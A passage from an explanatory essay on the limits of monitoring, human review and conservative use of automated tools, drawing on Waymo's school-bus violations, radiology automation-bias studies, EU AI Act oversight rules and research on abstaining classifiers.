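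The best-documented later incident happened on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, is still investigating the probable cause, but its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus stopped on a five-lane street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights on and two stop arms out. It was daylight, the weather was clear and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

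Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

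This failure differed from the one in the recall. In the autumn, the software cut short a stop that it should have continued, whereas in January the car stopped and waited, then relied on a wrong answer from a person. The November correction changed how the software weighs waiting for a school bus against getting out of the way, so it could have worked as intended and still not prevented the January failure. Halting operations during school hours would have prevented it whatever the cause.

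The NTSB also lists an incident on 14 January involving a bus on a route for students with special needs. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another on 25 March.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the agency acted because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the correction was fully installed. A recall query is not a finding that the correction failed. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

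Waymo also cites its overall record, claiming in NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) that it has 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR adds that two independent analyses support Waymo's claim that its cars are safer than human drivers. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026) reports a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious-injury crashes.

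These figures are a good argument against taking the whole fleet off the road, but they are much weaker evidence about how the cars behave around school buses. Encounters with school buses make up a small part of all driving, so a car can be far safer than a human driver on average and still have a failure region there.

### Why the counts don't give a failure rate

Several organisations have published counts of these incidents, and each has counted something different.

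| Source | Count | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 6 | May to 11 November 2025 | Cases reported by Atlanta's public schools |
| Austin ISD | 19 | 19 August to 14 November 2025 | Violations recorded in Austin |
| Waymo | 12 | 25 September to 14 November 2025 | Citations linked to the August release |
| NHTSA's recall query | Confidential | Before and after 17 November 2025 | All incidents the agency identified |

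The schools recorded 25 cases, but Waymo links only 12 citations to the August release. Some of the others probably had a different cause, since Atlanta's count begins in May, before that release. The public part of the recall query doesn't settle the matter. It lists eight citations from Austin, but the total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that draws on the agency's filing.

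Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. NHTSA (2025) asked for this number, vehicle by vehicle, in a letter of 3 December, but no public answer has appeared. In a separate investigation, which began after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, the agency asked how often each vehicle had driven through a school zone. That figure is blank in the public copy of Waymo's reply. The company has mentioned thousands of school-bus encounters a week. Two violations a week would be a rate of 0.1% if there were 2,000 encounters and 0.02% if there were 10,000.

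The chance of noticing a violation also varies. Austin's buses have cameras, but a district without them could have just as many violations and record hardly any. Once the story was in the news, school officials, reporters and two federal agencies were looking for more cases, so the counts could rise even if the cars' behaviour stayed the same.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the correction does not show whether they became less frequent, because the two periods are very different in length. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and 17 November 2025, and almost 51 weeks between that date and the recall query. Suppose the agency had identified 40 incidents in the first period and 60 in the second. Most would have come after the correction, yet the weekly number would have fallen from about 4.4 to 1.2. That would be a real improvement, though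 the cars would still have been passing buses about once a week.

Waymo's statement about citations is hard to interpret for similar reasons. The months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A violation also leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it, and the first event that Waymo's own monitoring found led to no citation. If n encounters produce no recognised failure, the 3/n limit applies only to failures that someone would have recognised. If those make up a share d of all failures, the limit on all failures is 3/(n × d), which is ten times weaker when d is 10%.

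Comparing Waymo with human drivers has the same difficulty. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the Austin district now sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes. Waymo accounts for a tiny share of these, but also for a tiny share of the traffic. Peña may be right that Waymo's cars do better than people, but to check this, outsiders would need to know how often each group met a stopped bus. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles and probably has most of the data on its own encounters, so it may well be able to calculate its rate even though the public cannot.

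### Monitoring medical tools

Waymo had several advantages that hospitals lack. The law defines exactly what counts as a violation, and the company updated its whole fleet in 12 days. Cameras on the buses and cars can also record violations, while a radiology department has no equivalent way to record missed diagnoses.

In the United States, manufacturers must report to the FDA when they learn that a medical device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm if they happened again. This works reasonably well for an infusion pump that stops pumping, because a nurse can see that it has stopped. An X-ray tool that misses a collapsed lung appears to be working normally. A doctor who later finds the collapse may blame the illness or a colleague, and may not know that software had read the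 image. With d this low, a small number of reports is weak evidence that a tool rarely fails.

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use, including how to detect when it gets worse. The request suggests that hospitals and manufacturers did not yet have a settled method.

Outcomes that take a long time to appear are a problem for monitoring, even when someone counts them carefully. By the time the Swedish breast-screening trial reported on interval cancers, a newer version of its software already existed. A health service that relied on interval cancers to monitor such a tool would often be learning about a version it no longer used.

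Article 72 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk to look actively for failures. Providers must set up monitoring, in proportion to the risks, that collects and analyses data on performance throughout the AI system's life. The data can come from the organisations that use the system or from other sources, and the provider must use it to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The technical documentation must include a written monitoring plan.

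This could raise d considerably, since a maker who looks for failures will find more than one who waits for complaints. But the article doesn't set the share of failures that monitoring has to find, and it can't make outcomes arrive sooner. The EU has also delayed the Act's high-risk duties until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

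### When monitoring is enough

A spam filter does not need a trustworthy operating envelope. People use it constantly, and anyone who finds a legitimate email in the junk folder can move it back. Its maker can test a fix by running the same messages through the corrected version. Even if users report only one mistake in a hundred, the mistakes that come before a typical report do little harm, provided most people check the folder now and then.

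Frequent use matters most after a repair. Suppose a tool fails once in 1,000 uses and people recognise 10% of the failures, so they recognise one failure per 10,000 uses. If a repair changed nothing, there would still be a 5% chance of recognising no failures in the next 30,000 uses, so the operator needs about that many uses without a recognised failure to be 95% confident that the repair made any difference. A large email service handles 30,000 messages in moments, but a hospital that processes 50,000 images a year would wait about seven months, and its supplier might well have changed the software again by then.

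Testing a correction on the old failures is faster, but it can mislead, as it did with KataGo's repairs. Waymo validated its correction before installing it, and the correction addressed the cause its engineers had found, but it could not address a remote worker's mistake.

Driverless cars meet some of these conditions. They drive a great deal, and their violations are often visible. Those violations are usually harmless, but a child's death would be irreversible, so monitoring can protect people only if the operator responds to the harmless violations in time. The safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating once there is proof that its cars are breaking road rules. He also points out, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, that Waymo could have put safety drivers in its cars.

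Waymo responded differently to another problem in 2026, when its cars could slow down for a flooded road and then drive into the water. According to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), the company tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April, while it was still developing a permanent remedy. With the school buses, it had kept the cars on the road at school hours and relied on the repair.

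How well monitoring works for the X-ray tool depends on what the hospital lets it do. If it only reorders the queue, a radiologist still reads every image, so the hospital recognises most failures on the same day. If it removes images it classifies as normal, nobody reads the ones that would reveal its mistakes. Letting the tool remove images raises the effect bound and also lowers d, so monitoring becomes much weaker when the hospital needs it most.

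## Human review as a substitute

A radiologist who reads every image can correct the tool's mistakes before they affect a patient, whereas monitoring usually finds them afterwards. But for her review to make up for an untrustworthy operating envelope, she has to catch the mistakes the tool makes on images that meet every declared condition. She can't be told which of these images to check more carefully, because nobody knows where the tool fails.

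### How much a reviewer has to catch

Suppose the tool gets a share p of its answers wrong. A reviewer catches a share c of those errors, but she also overturns a share w of the correct answers by mistake. The share of wrong answers after review is

p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × w.

If the tool errs 2% of the time and the reviewer catches 60% of its errors but wrongly overturns 1% of its correct answers, the final error rate is 0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 1.78%, hardly better than 2%. In 10,000 cases, the reviewer removes 120 errors and adds 98. The remote worker who told a stopped Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals made the second kind of mistake, overturning a correct answer.

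Review lowers the error rate only if c/w is greater than (1 − p)/p, where p is the tool's error rate, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and w is the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overturns. When p is 2%, c must be more than 49 times w. This threshold rises as the tool gets more accurate. If the tool errs only 0.5% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overturns 1% of correct answers nearly doubles the error rate, even if she catches all of the tool's mistakes.

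The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is often unfair to the reviewer. If the tool's 200 errors were all missed diagnoses and her 98 were all false alarms, she would have prevented 120 missed diagnoses while causing 98 unnecessary checks, which most hospitals would accept.

A bigger problem is that c may be lower in the failure region than elsewhere. If it falls to 20% there, four in five of the region's errors get past her. Suppose half of the tool's errors come from that region:

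| Wrong answers in 10,000 cases | Tool alone | Reviewer catches 60% everywhere | Reviewer catches 20% in the failure region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool errors that remain | 200 | 80 | 120 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 98 | 98 |
| **Total** | **200** | **178** | **218** |

In the last column, the hospital pays for a reviewer and gets more wrong answers than it would have had without her.

### Learning where a tool fails

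A reviewer could do better if she learned where the tool tends to go wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, studied how people learn this. They use the term "error boundary" for the division between the inputs a tool gets right and those it gets wrong.

The researchers had online workers play a game in which an AI called Marvin inspected objects on an assembly line for defects. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button that computed the correct one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and the button earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects themselves and could make money only by learning when to distrust Marvin. The workers saw the result after every round.

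In one version, Marvin was wrong only about small circles. One worker needed about 45 rounds to work this out. The worker first concluded that small red circles were the problem and then lost money on small blue ones.

Workers earned less when describing Marvin's errors took two rules (say, red squares and small circles) instead of one, and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features. Inconsistent errors also made learning harder. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and on no others, the share of workers making the best choice rose towards 100%. When Marvin also erred on 15% of the remaining objects, that share stayed close to 50%. The payments may explain some of this. Accepting Marvin's answer on those remaining objects earned only 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, so workers had little reason to learn to trust it.

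A radiologist learning where an X-ray tool fails has a much harder task than these workers. She may have no words for the features that matter, the tool makes some errors on every kind of image, and she often never hears how a case turned out. Bansal and colleagues point out that two cases can differ for the model but look identical to a person, so the errors will seem random to her. This kind of learning should therefore work worst when a tool's competence region is opaque. For example, strong Go players used KataGo for years without noticing its weakness with rings.

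What a reviewer has learned can also go out of date. In earlier work, Bansal's group found that updating to a more accurate model can make a team perform worse if the new model errs on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

Developers could tell reviewers where the tool is weak. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes showing users how an AI performs on particular subgroups of cases. But developers first have to discover those subgroups by testing, so the descriptions cover only the weaknesses already found.

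### Experiments with wrong advice

Marvin's users could press a button to get the right answer. A radiologist has to judge the image herself while seeing the tool's suggestion, which exposes her to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues measured how strong this tendency is. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, and gave them suggested ratings that they said came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

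| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment's design limits how well these percentages apply to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how doctors respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. Real tools should also be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers had no comparison with unaided reading. If the 12 mammograms were unusually difficult, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong even without the AI's advice.

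Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did make that comparison, using a commercial tool. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. Working alone, the readers found a median of 71% of these cancers. With the AI they found 39%, and eye-tracking cameras recorded their gaze stopping slightly less often on these images.

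A hospital that tested its readers without the tool would expect them to catch 71% of the cancers the software misses, but they catch 39% with the tool running. The readers could see many of these cancers but were less likely to report them when the software had marked nothing.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead readers in the same way. On 14 normal mammograms that the AI had wrongly flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these mammograms. Six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did after the AI had marked three areas with scores between 10 and 35 out of 100. The low scores may have reassured them. This was a pilot study with few readers and an unusually high share of AI errors, so the percentages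 may not hold elsewhere.

Experience gave more protection in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. On scans where the AI pointed to an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without AI. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice about mammograms in around a third of cases.

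Other recent mammography studies look much better for doctors using AI tools. In one covered by Diagnostic Imaging (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara, and their reading time and the share of cancers they found did not differ significantly. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Pesapane describes another study, published a week after Taib's results, in which AI brought general radiologists closer to the cancer detection rate of breast specialists. These findings are compatible with Taib's, because a tool that is usually right can improve a doctor's average while making her less likely to catch the cases it gets wrong.

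An obvious remedy is for the software to show its reasons. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Jabbour and colleagues (2023). They showed 457 clinicians in 13 US states descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. The clinicians saw predictions from an ordinary AI model for some patients and from a deliberately biased one for others. One biased model, for example, relied on whether the patient was over 80. Half of the clinicians also saw images highlighting the areas the model had used.

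Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with explanations. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and still lowered it by 9.1 with them, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. The difference between those two losses could easily be due to chance.

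We can use these figures to estimate how often a tool can fail before it stops helping. If a share s of patients get biased predictions, the tool without explanations helps on average only if 2.9 × (1 − s) > 11.3 × s, so s must be below about 20%. Most tools on the market probably meet that condition across all their patients. But a clinic whose patients fall mostly in the failure region would be worse off with the tool than without it, even if a doctor reviews every answer.

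### When the tool is better than the reviewer

Deferring to a tool is often sensible. Suppose the X-ray tool errs on 1% of standing images and 41% of bedside images, as in the earlier example, while a reviewer working alone errs on 10% of both, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 standing images, there will be about 9 where only the reviewer is right and about 99 where only the tool is right. She is right in only one of every twelve disagreements, so she should usually defer to the tool on these images.

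In 1,000 bedside images, she will be right and the tool wrong about 369 times, and the reverse will happen 59 times. She is right in 86% of these disagreements, so she should trust her own judgment in them.

If bedside images make up 5% of the work, a reviewer who knows about the weakness can follow the tool on standing images and her own judgement on bedside ones, for an overall error rate of 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10% = 1.45%. If she doesn't know about it, she can always follow the tool, which gives 3%, or always follow her own judgement, which gives 10%. Using her own judgement on bedside images therefore about halves the tool's error rate, but she can do this only if someone has told her that posture matters. Automation bias on the images where the tool fails may partly come from a habit of following the tool that works well on other images.

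*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

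Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. They cite experiments on two tasks where the AI was right 73% of the time on each. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference across the experiments they reviewed.

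For a hospital where a doctor would otherwise work alone, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and it favours using the tool. But the results count against relying on review to correct a tool that outperforms every available reviewer. A Go professional who disagrees with KataGo is nearly always wrong, so the rare case in which she is right is easy to dismiss.

The experiments may underestimate what people can learn to do. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's analysis. The typical experiment had 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback. Participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten of the papers. Without feedback, human–AI combinations tended to do worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.17), and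 with feedback they tended to do better (g = 0.12), though neither figure clearly differed from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers (g = −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it).

This is encouraging, but no experiment in the set varied feedback alone, so something else about those studies could account for the difference. Berger and colleagues also warn that delayed or unreliable feedback hinders learning, and in breast screening feedback can arrive years late. As a practical response, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's, and to write one line whenever the two disagree. After a year, he says, the record shows where the tool fails in that department. It would miss cancers that both the radiologist and the AI overlooked, but it could reveal a weakness like the one with bedside images.

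### Outputs that people can check

Review works much better when someone can test an answer without relying on the tool or on their own impression of the answer. If a program predicts that a molecule will bind to a protein, chemists can make the molecule and measure whether it does. If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a proof checker (a program that verifies each step against fixed rules) will reject an invalid step however convincing it looks. In the arithmetic above, c is then close to 100% and w is close to zero, even in the failure region, because the test doesn't depend on how the tool found its answer.

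Such checks still leave gaps. A laboratory that tests only the molecules a program recommends will find out which of them fail, but it won't find the good drugs the program rejected. A binding test won't show whether a molecule is poisonous. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to judge whether that statement means what the mathematician intended. Most medical images have no equivalent check that is quick and cheap, or hospitals would use it instead of the tool.

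A reviewer can also help when she has information the tool lacks. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor who knows whether a patient really takes the prescribed medicine, which isn't in the health records. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is struggling to breathe even if the X-ray tool reports nothing. The reviewer's mistakes then have different causes from the tool's, and she has a reason to doubt its answer even if she knows nothing about the network. In Taib's experiment, by contrast, the readers and the AI judged the same images.

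In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared two ways of using a general language model for social science research on four datasets. In one, the model ran the whole project. In the other, ordinary code prepared the data and did the statistics, and people had to approve the research question, the method and the final publication. Independent experts found critical failures in 72 of 100 runs of the first version and 16 of 100 runs of the second. The failure rate fell most, from 88% to 16%, on population registers from Qing-dynasty China, which the model had probably seen little of in training.

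A smaller follow-up experiment suggested that the human approvals and the ordinary code each helped. Reviewers had more trouble with methods than with anything else, and 35% of the runs in the safer version still failed to meet the experts' standard for showing cause and effect. Deciding whether a method isolates a cause takes judgement, while reviewers can easily look up whether a dataset contains a variable.

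### Rules that require human oversight

Many laws require a person to oversee important automated decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such laws, proposals and guidelines. Green argues that most of the evidence shows people can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make flawed tools look safe enough to adopt.

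Green cites a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use a program that may not change any sentence when it can only improve sentences by changing some of them.

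He also objects that oversight moves the blame from those who chose the tool to those who operate it. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched his face. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. A hospital could likewise blame a radiologist for errors in a failure region that nobody had told her about.

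Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence comes largely from courts, police and welfare offices, where officials have their own prejudices and often never learn whether a decision was right. Breast screening has measurable outcomes, and in the MASAI trial radiologists working with software did not miss substantially more cancers. A reviewer can also stop a tool that has obviously gone wrong. Green reports that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many erroneous scores from a screening tool.

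Green doesn't want to remove people from these decisions. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to show that the planned oversight works and then obtain public approval. MASAI is roughly the kind of evidence he asks for, so the reply and the objection are closer than they first appear. His argument does rule out adding a reviewer and assuming she will catch the errors.

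Even a good result may not last, because skills fade without practice. Green cites research going back to 1983 on how automating part of a job can make the rest harder and weaken the skills it requires. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group did far fewer readings, and a trial that recruited for under two years can't show how well they would read after ten years of doing fewer.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

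- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system or stop it

Organisations that use these systems must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements go further than many of the policies in Green's survey, which often require only that a person be present. But overseers can learn a system's limits from the provider only if the provider knows them. Article 13 obliges the provider to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, and an undiscovered failure region is neither known nor foreseeable. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since Green cites studies in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions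 to verify the machine's answers. Article 14 also does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance, such as facial recognition cameras. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. If two reviewers each catch 39% of errors independently, together they will catch about 63%. In practice they are likely to do worse, because both have seen the same suggestion from the machine.

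## Conservative use as a substitute

A hospital that doubts both the X-ray tool's label and its own reviewers can still use the tool cautiously. It could run the tool only on outpatients, or act only on its high-confidence answers. It could also run the tool on every patient but use it only to reorder the reading queue. People call all of these conservative use, but they depend on different kinds of knowledge.

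Running the tool on fewer patients restricts its inputs. This lowers the error rate only if the tool does worse on the excluded cases than on the remaining ones, so whoever chooses which cases to exclude needs some idea of where the tool works. Letting the tool only reorder the queue restricts its effects. The hospital then has to know how its queue works and how long a reading can safely wait, but it doesn't need to know anything about the network.

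### Choosing the safe cases

Staff who restrict a tool's inputs have to use attributes they can check, such as age, ward or scanner. Operating envelopes are defined by the same attributes, and the hospital became cautious because it doubted that these attributes show where the tool fails. The restriction therefore seems to depend on knowledge the hospital lacked.

Suppose the tool errs on 1% of 50,000 images a year, and the hospital limits it to patients under 60, who account for half the images. If errors are equally common at all ages, they fall from 500 a year to 250, but the hospital also loses half the benefit, and each remaining patient faces the same risk as before. Bedside images of younger patients still reach the tool.

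A defender of input restriction can reply that the hospital only needs a smaller set of cases with better evidence, and can identify one without finding the edge of the competence region. If it tests the tool on 3,000 randomly chosen images of standing adults and finds no failures, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate for such images. Staff can use the tool on images of that kind and read all the others themselves. They will probably exclude many images that the tool would have read correctly, which takes more of their time but is otherwise harmless.

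This is a good reply because the attributes only have to identify a group of patients, not explain the failures. But staff must be able to tell whether a new image comes from that group, and the test still requires a fair sample and a stable mix of patients.

The reply is much less useful when failures are scattered among ordinary-looking cases, because every group the staff can describe may then have about the same error rate. A test would at least show the hospital that its restriction doesn't help. The hospital would be worse off if the tool passed the test and the mix of patients then changed, as in the earlier example of patients with an old type of implant. An opponent who can choose cases inside the permitted group can cause the same problem deliberately.

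Breast screening offers an example of a restriction based on measured errors. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a Swiss programme that used three types of machine. With one threshold for all three, the AI flagged 90.5% of the cancers on Siemens images and the same share on GE images, but only 65.7% on Philips images. Lowering the threshold for the Philips machine raised its share to 77.1%. The researchers conclude that programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines.

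Staff could easily apply that restriction, since they know which machine took each image. But the evidence for it is fairly limited. Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% runs from 48% to 81%.

The type of machine may also be too coarse an attribute. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a British programme in which an AI recalled 48.3% of women at its vendor's threshold and 13.0% after local adjustment. The rate then roughly tripled when the mammography equipment received a software upgrade. A rule that allowed the AI only on that equipment would still have allowed it after the upgrade. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, recommend checking thresholds in every new clinical setting before the AI is used.

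### How abstention works

A tool can abstain by giving no answer and passing the case to a person. This restricts the tool's inputs without anyone having to describe what the doubtful cases have in common, so abstention may avoid the circularity that affects restrictions by age or scanner.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines the method with a score and a threshold. The tool computes a score for each input, often the probability the network assigns to its top answer. It answers if the score is at or above the threshold and abstains otherwise. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, the share of cases the tool answers. It should also lower the error rate among those answers, as long as the score tends to be higher when the tool is right.

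Suppose a tool gets 4% of 10,000 cases wrong, and its makers set a threshold so that it answers only the 70% it is most confident about. It gets 1% of these 7,000 cases wrong. Then conditions change, perhaps because a hospital using it buys new scanners, and the error rate among answers above the threshold rises to 3%.

| | Cases answered | Error rate among answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
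| **No abstention** | 10,000 | 4% | 400 |
| **Most confident 70%** | 7,000 | 1% | 70 |
| **Same threshold after the shift** | 7,000 | 3% | 210 |

Before the shift, abstention works very well. Of the 400 errors the tool would make if it answered every case, 330 are among the 3,000 cases it refers to a person, an error rate of 11%. After the shift, the tool makes three times as many errors as the hospital planned for. The table assumes that it still answers 7,000 cases, so staff get no warning from the number of referrals. If the new scanners also lowered the scores, referrals would rise and staff would have a reason to investigate.

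A perfect score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. The tool in the example could then answer 9,600 cases without error. Rabanser and Papernot measure how far real tools fall short of this ideal. They attribute the shortfall to ambiguous cases that no score could settle, networks that are too simple for the task, and scores that rank confident errors above less confident correct answers. Developers often adjust a network's confidence so that answers given 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, but this does little to improve abstention because it mostly leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

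The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a referral. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) credits C. K. Chow with working out in 1970 which cases a system should decline when each refusal carries a stated penalty. If one wrong answer is as bad as 20 referrals, the tool should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below 1 in 20. Applying this rule requires knowing the true chance of error, but the tool has only its score.

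### Abstention in stable conditions

When new cases resemble the old ones, a small amount of labelled data can justify a threshold for accepting a tool's answers. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes, and it was wrong on 7.1% of 10,000 test photographs. He then used 1,000 other photographs with known answers to look for a threshold that would keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%.

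For each candidate threshold, he counted the errors among the accepted photographs and calculated an upper limit on the true error rate, much as the 3/n rule does for a test without failures. He made the limits stricter because he tried 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. With the best score, the network answered 84.8% of the test photographs and got 2.05% of those wrong. That is about 174 wrong answers, compared with 708 if it had answered every photograph. It would have been wrong on about a third of the photographs it declined.

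With only 250 labelled photographs, two of the five scores could not support any threshold at the 5% target. The experiment used only one network and one set of photographs. Gogulapati states that the guarantee covers an average over photographs from the same population, not individual photographs or arbitrary shifts in that population.

A mammography study shows the same trade-off when doctors take over the doubtful cases. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, radiologists working alone found 85.7% of cancers in the internal test data, and the AI alone found 84.2%. When the AI triaged 60.7% of the examinations and left the uncertain ones to radiologists, the two together found 89.7%, with slightly fewer false alarms than the radiologists produced alone. Detection fell to 88.0% when the AI triaged 71.1% of examinations and rose to 90.8%, though with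 more false alarms, when it triaged only 42.1%. The AI was a little worse than the doctors overall, but it was useful because it could identify many of the cases where it was likely to be right.

### A test on unfamiliar images

Müller, Radev and colleagues tested whether abstention still works when conditions change. They combined nine image classifiers with nine scores on 32 tasks, for 2,592 experiments. In each task, the classifier learned from several kinds of image and then had to classify a kind it had never seen. In one task, it learned from photographs, paintings and sketches, and then had to recognise the same objects in cartoons.

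The researchers set the threshold so that the classifier would accept 95% of familiar images. They couldn't use the new images to choose it, because a developer wouldn't have them. They then compared the classifier's accuracy on the new images it accepted with its original accuracy on familiar ones.

The tasks came from six image collections. For each collection, the table gives the median result of the score that came closest to restoring the original accuracy.

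| Image collection | Accuracy on accepted new images, compared with the original | New images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **PACS** (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | Equal | 66% |
| **SVIRO** (car interiors) | Equal | 19% to 67%, depending on the score |
| **DomainNet** (objects in several styles) | 6 points lower | 85% |
| **VLCS** (photographs from four sources) | 8 points lower | 85% |
| **Terra Incognita** (wild animals at different sites) | 8 points lower | 37% |
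| **OfficeHome** (everyday objects) | 12 points lower | 84% |

The median accuracy returned to its original level in only two of the six collections. Accuracy recovered fully in ten of the 54 pairings of a score with a collection, and eight of those ten were on the car interiors. Abstention still helped in most of the other pairings. On Terra Incognita, abstaining based on the distance to the nearest training images raised accuracy by 32 points compared with answering everything, but it meant declining 63% of the images.

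Results for the network's own confidence on Terra Incognita were much worse. Classifiers that used it accepted 85% of the new images, compared with 95% at familiar sites, but their accuracy on those images was 38 points below the original. An operator watching the number of referrals would have seen a modest increase and could easily have missed the drop in accuracy.

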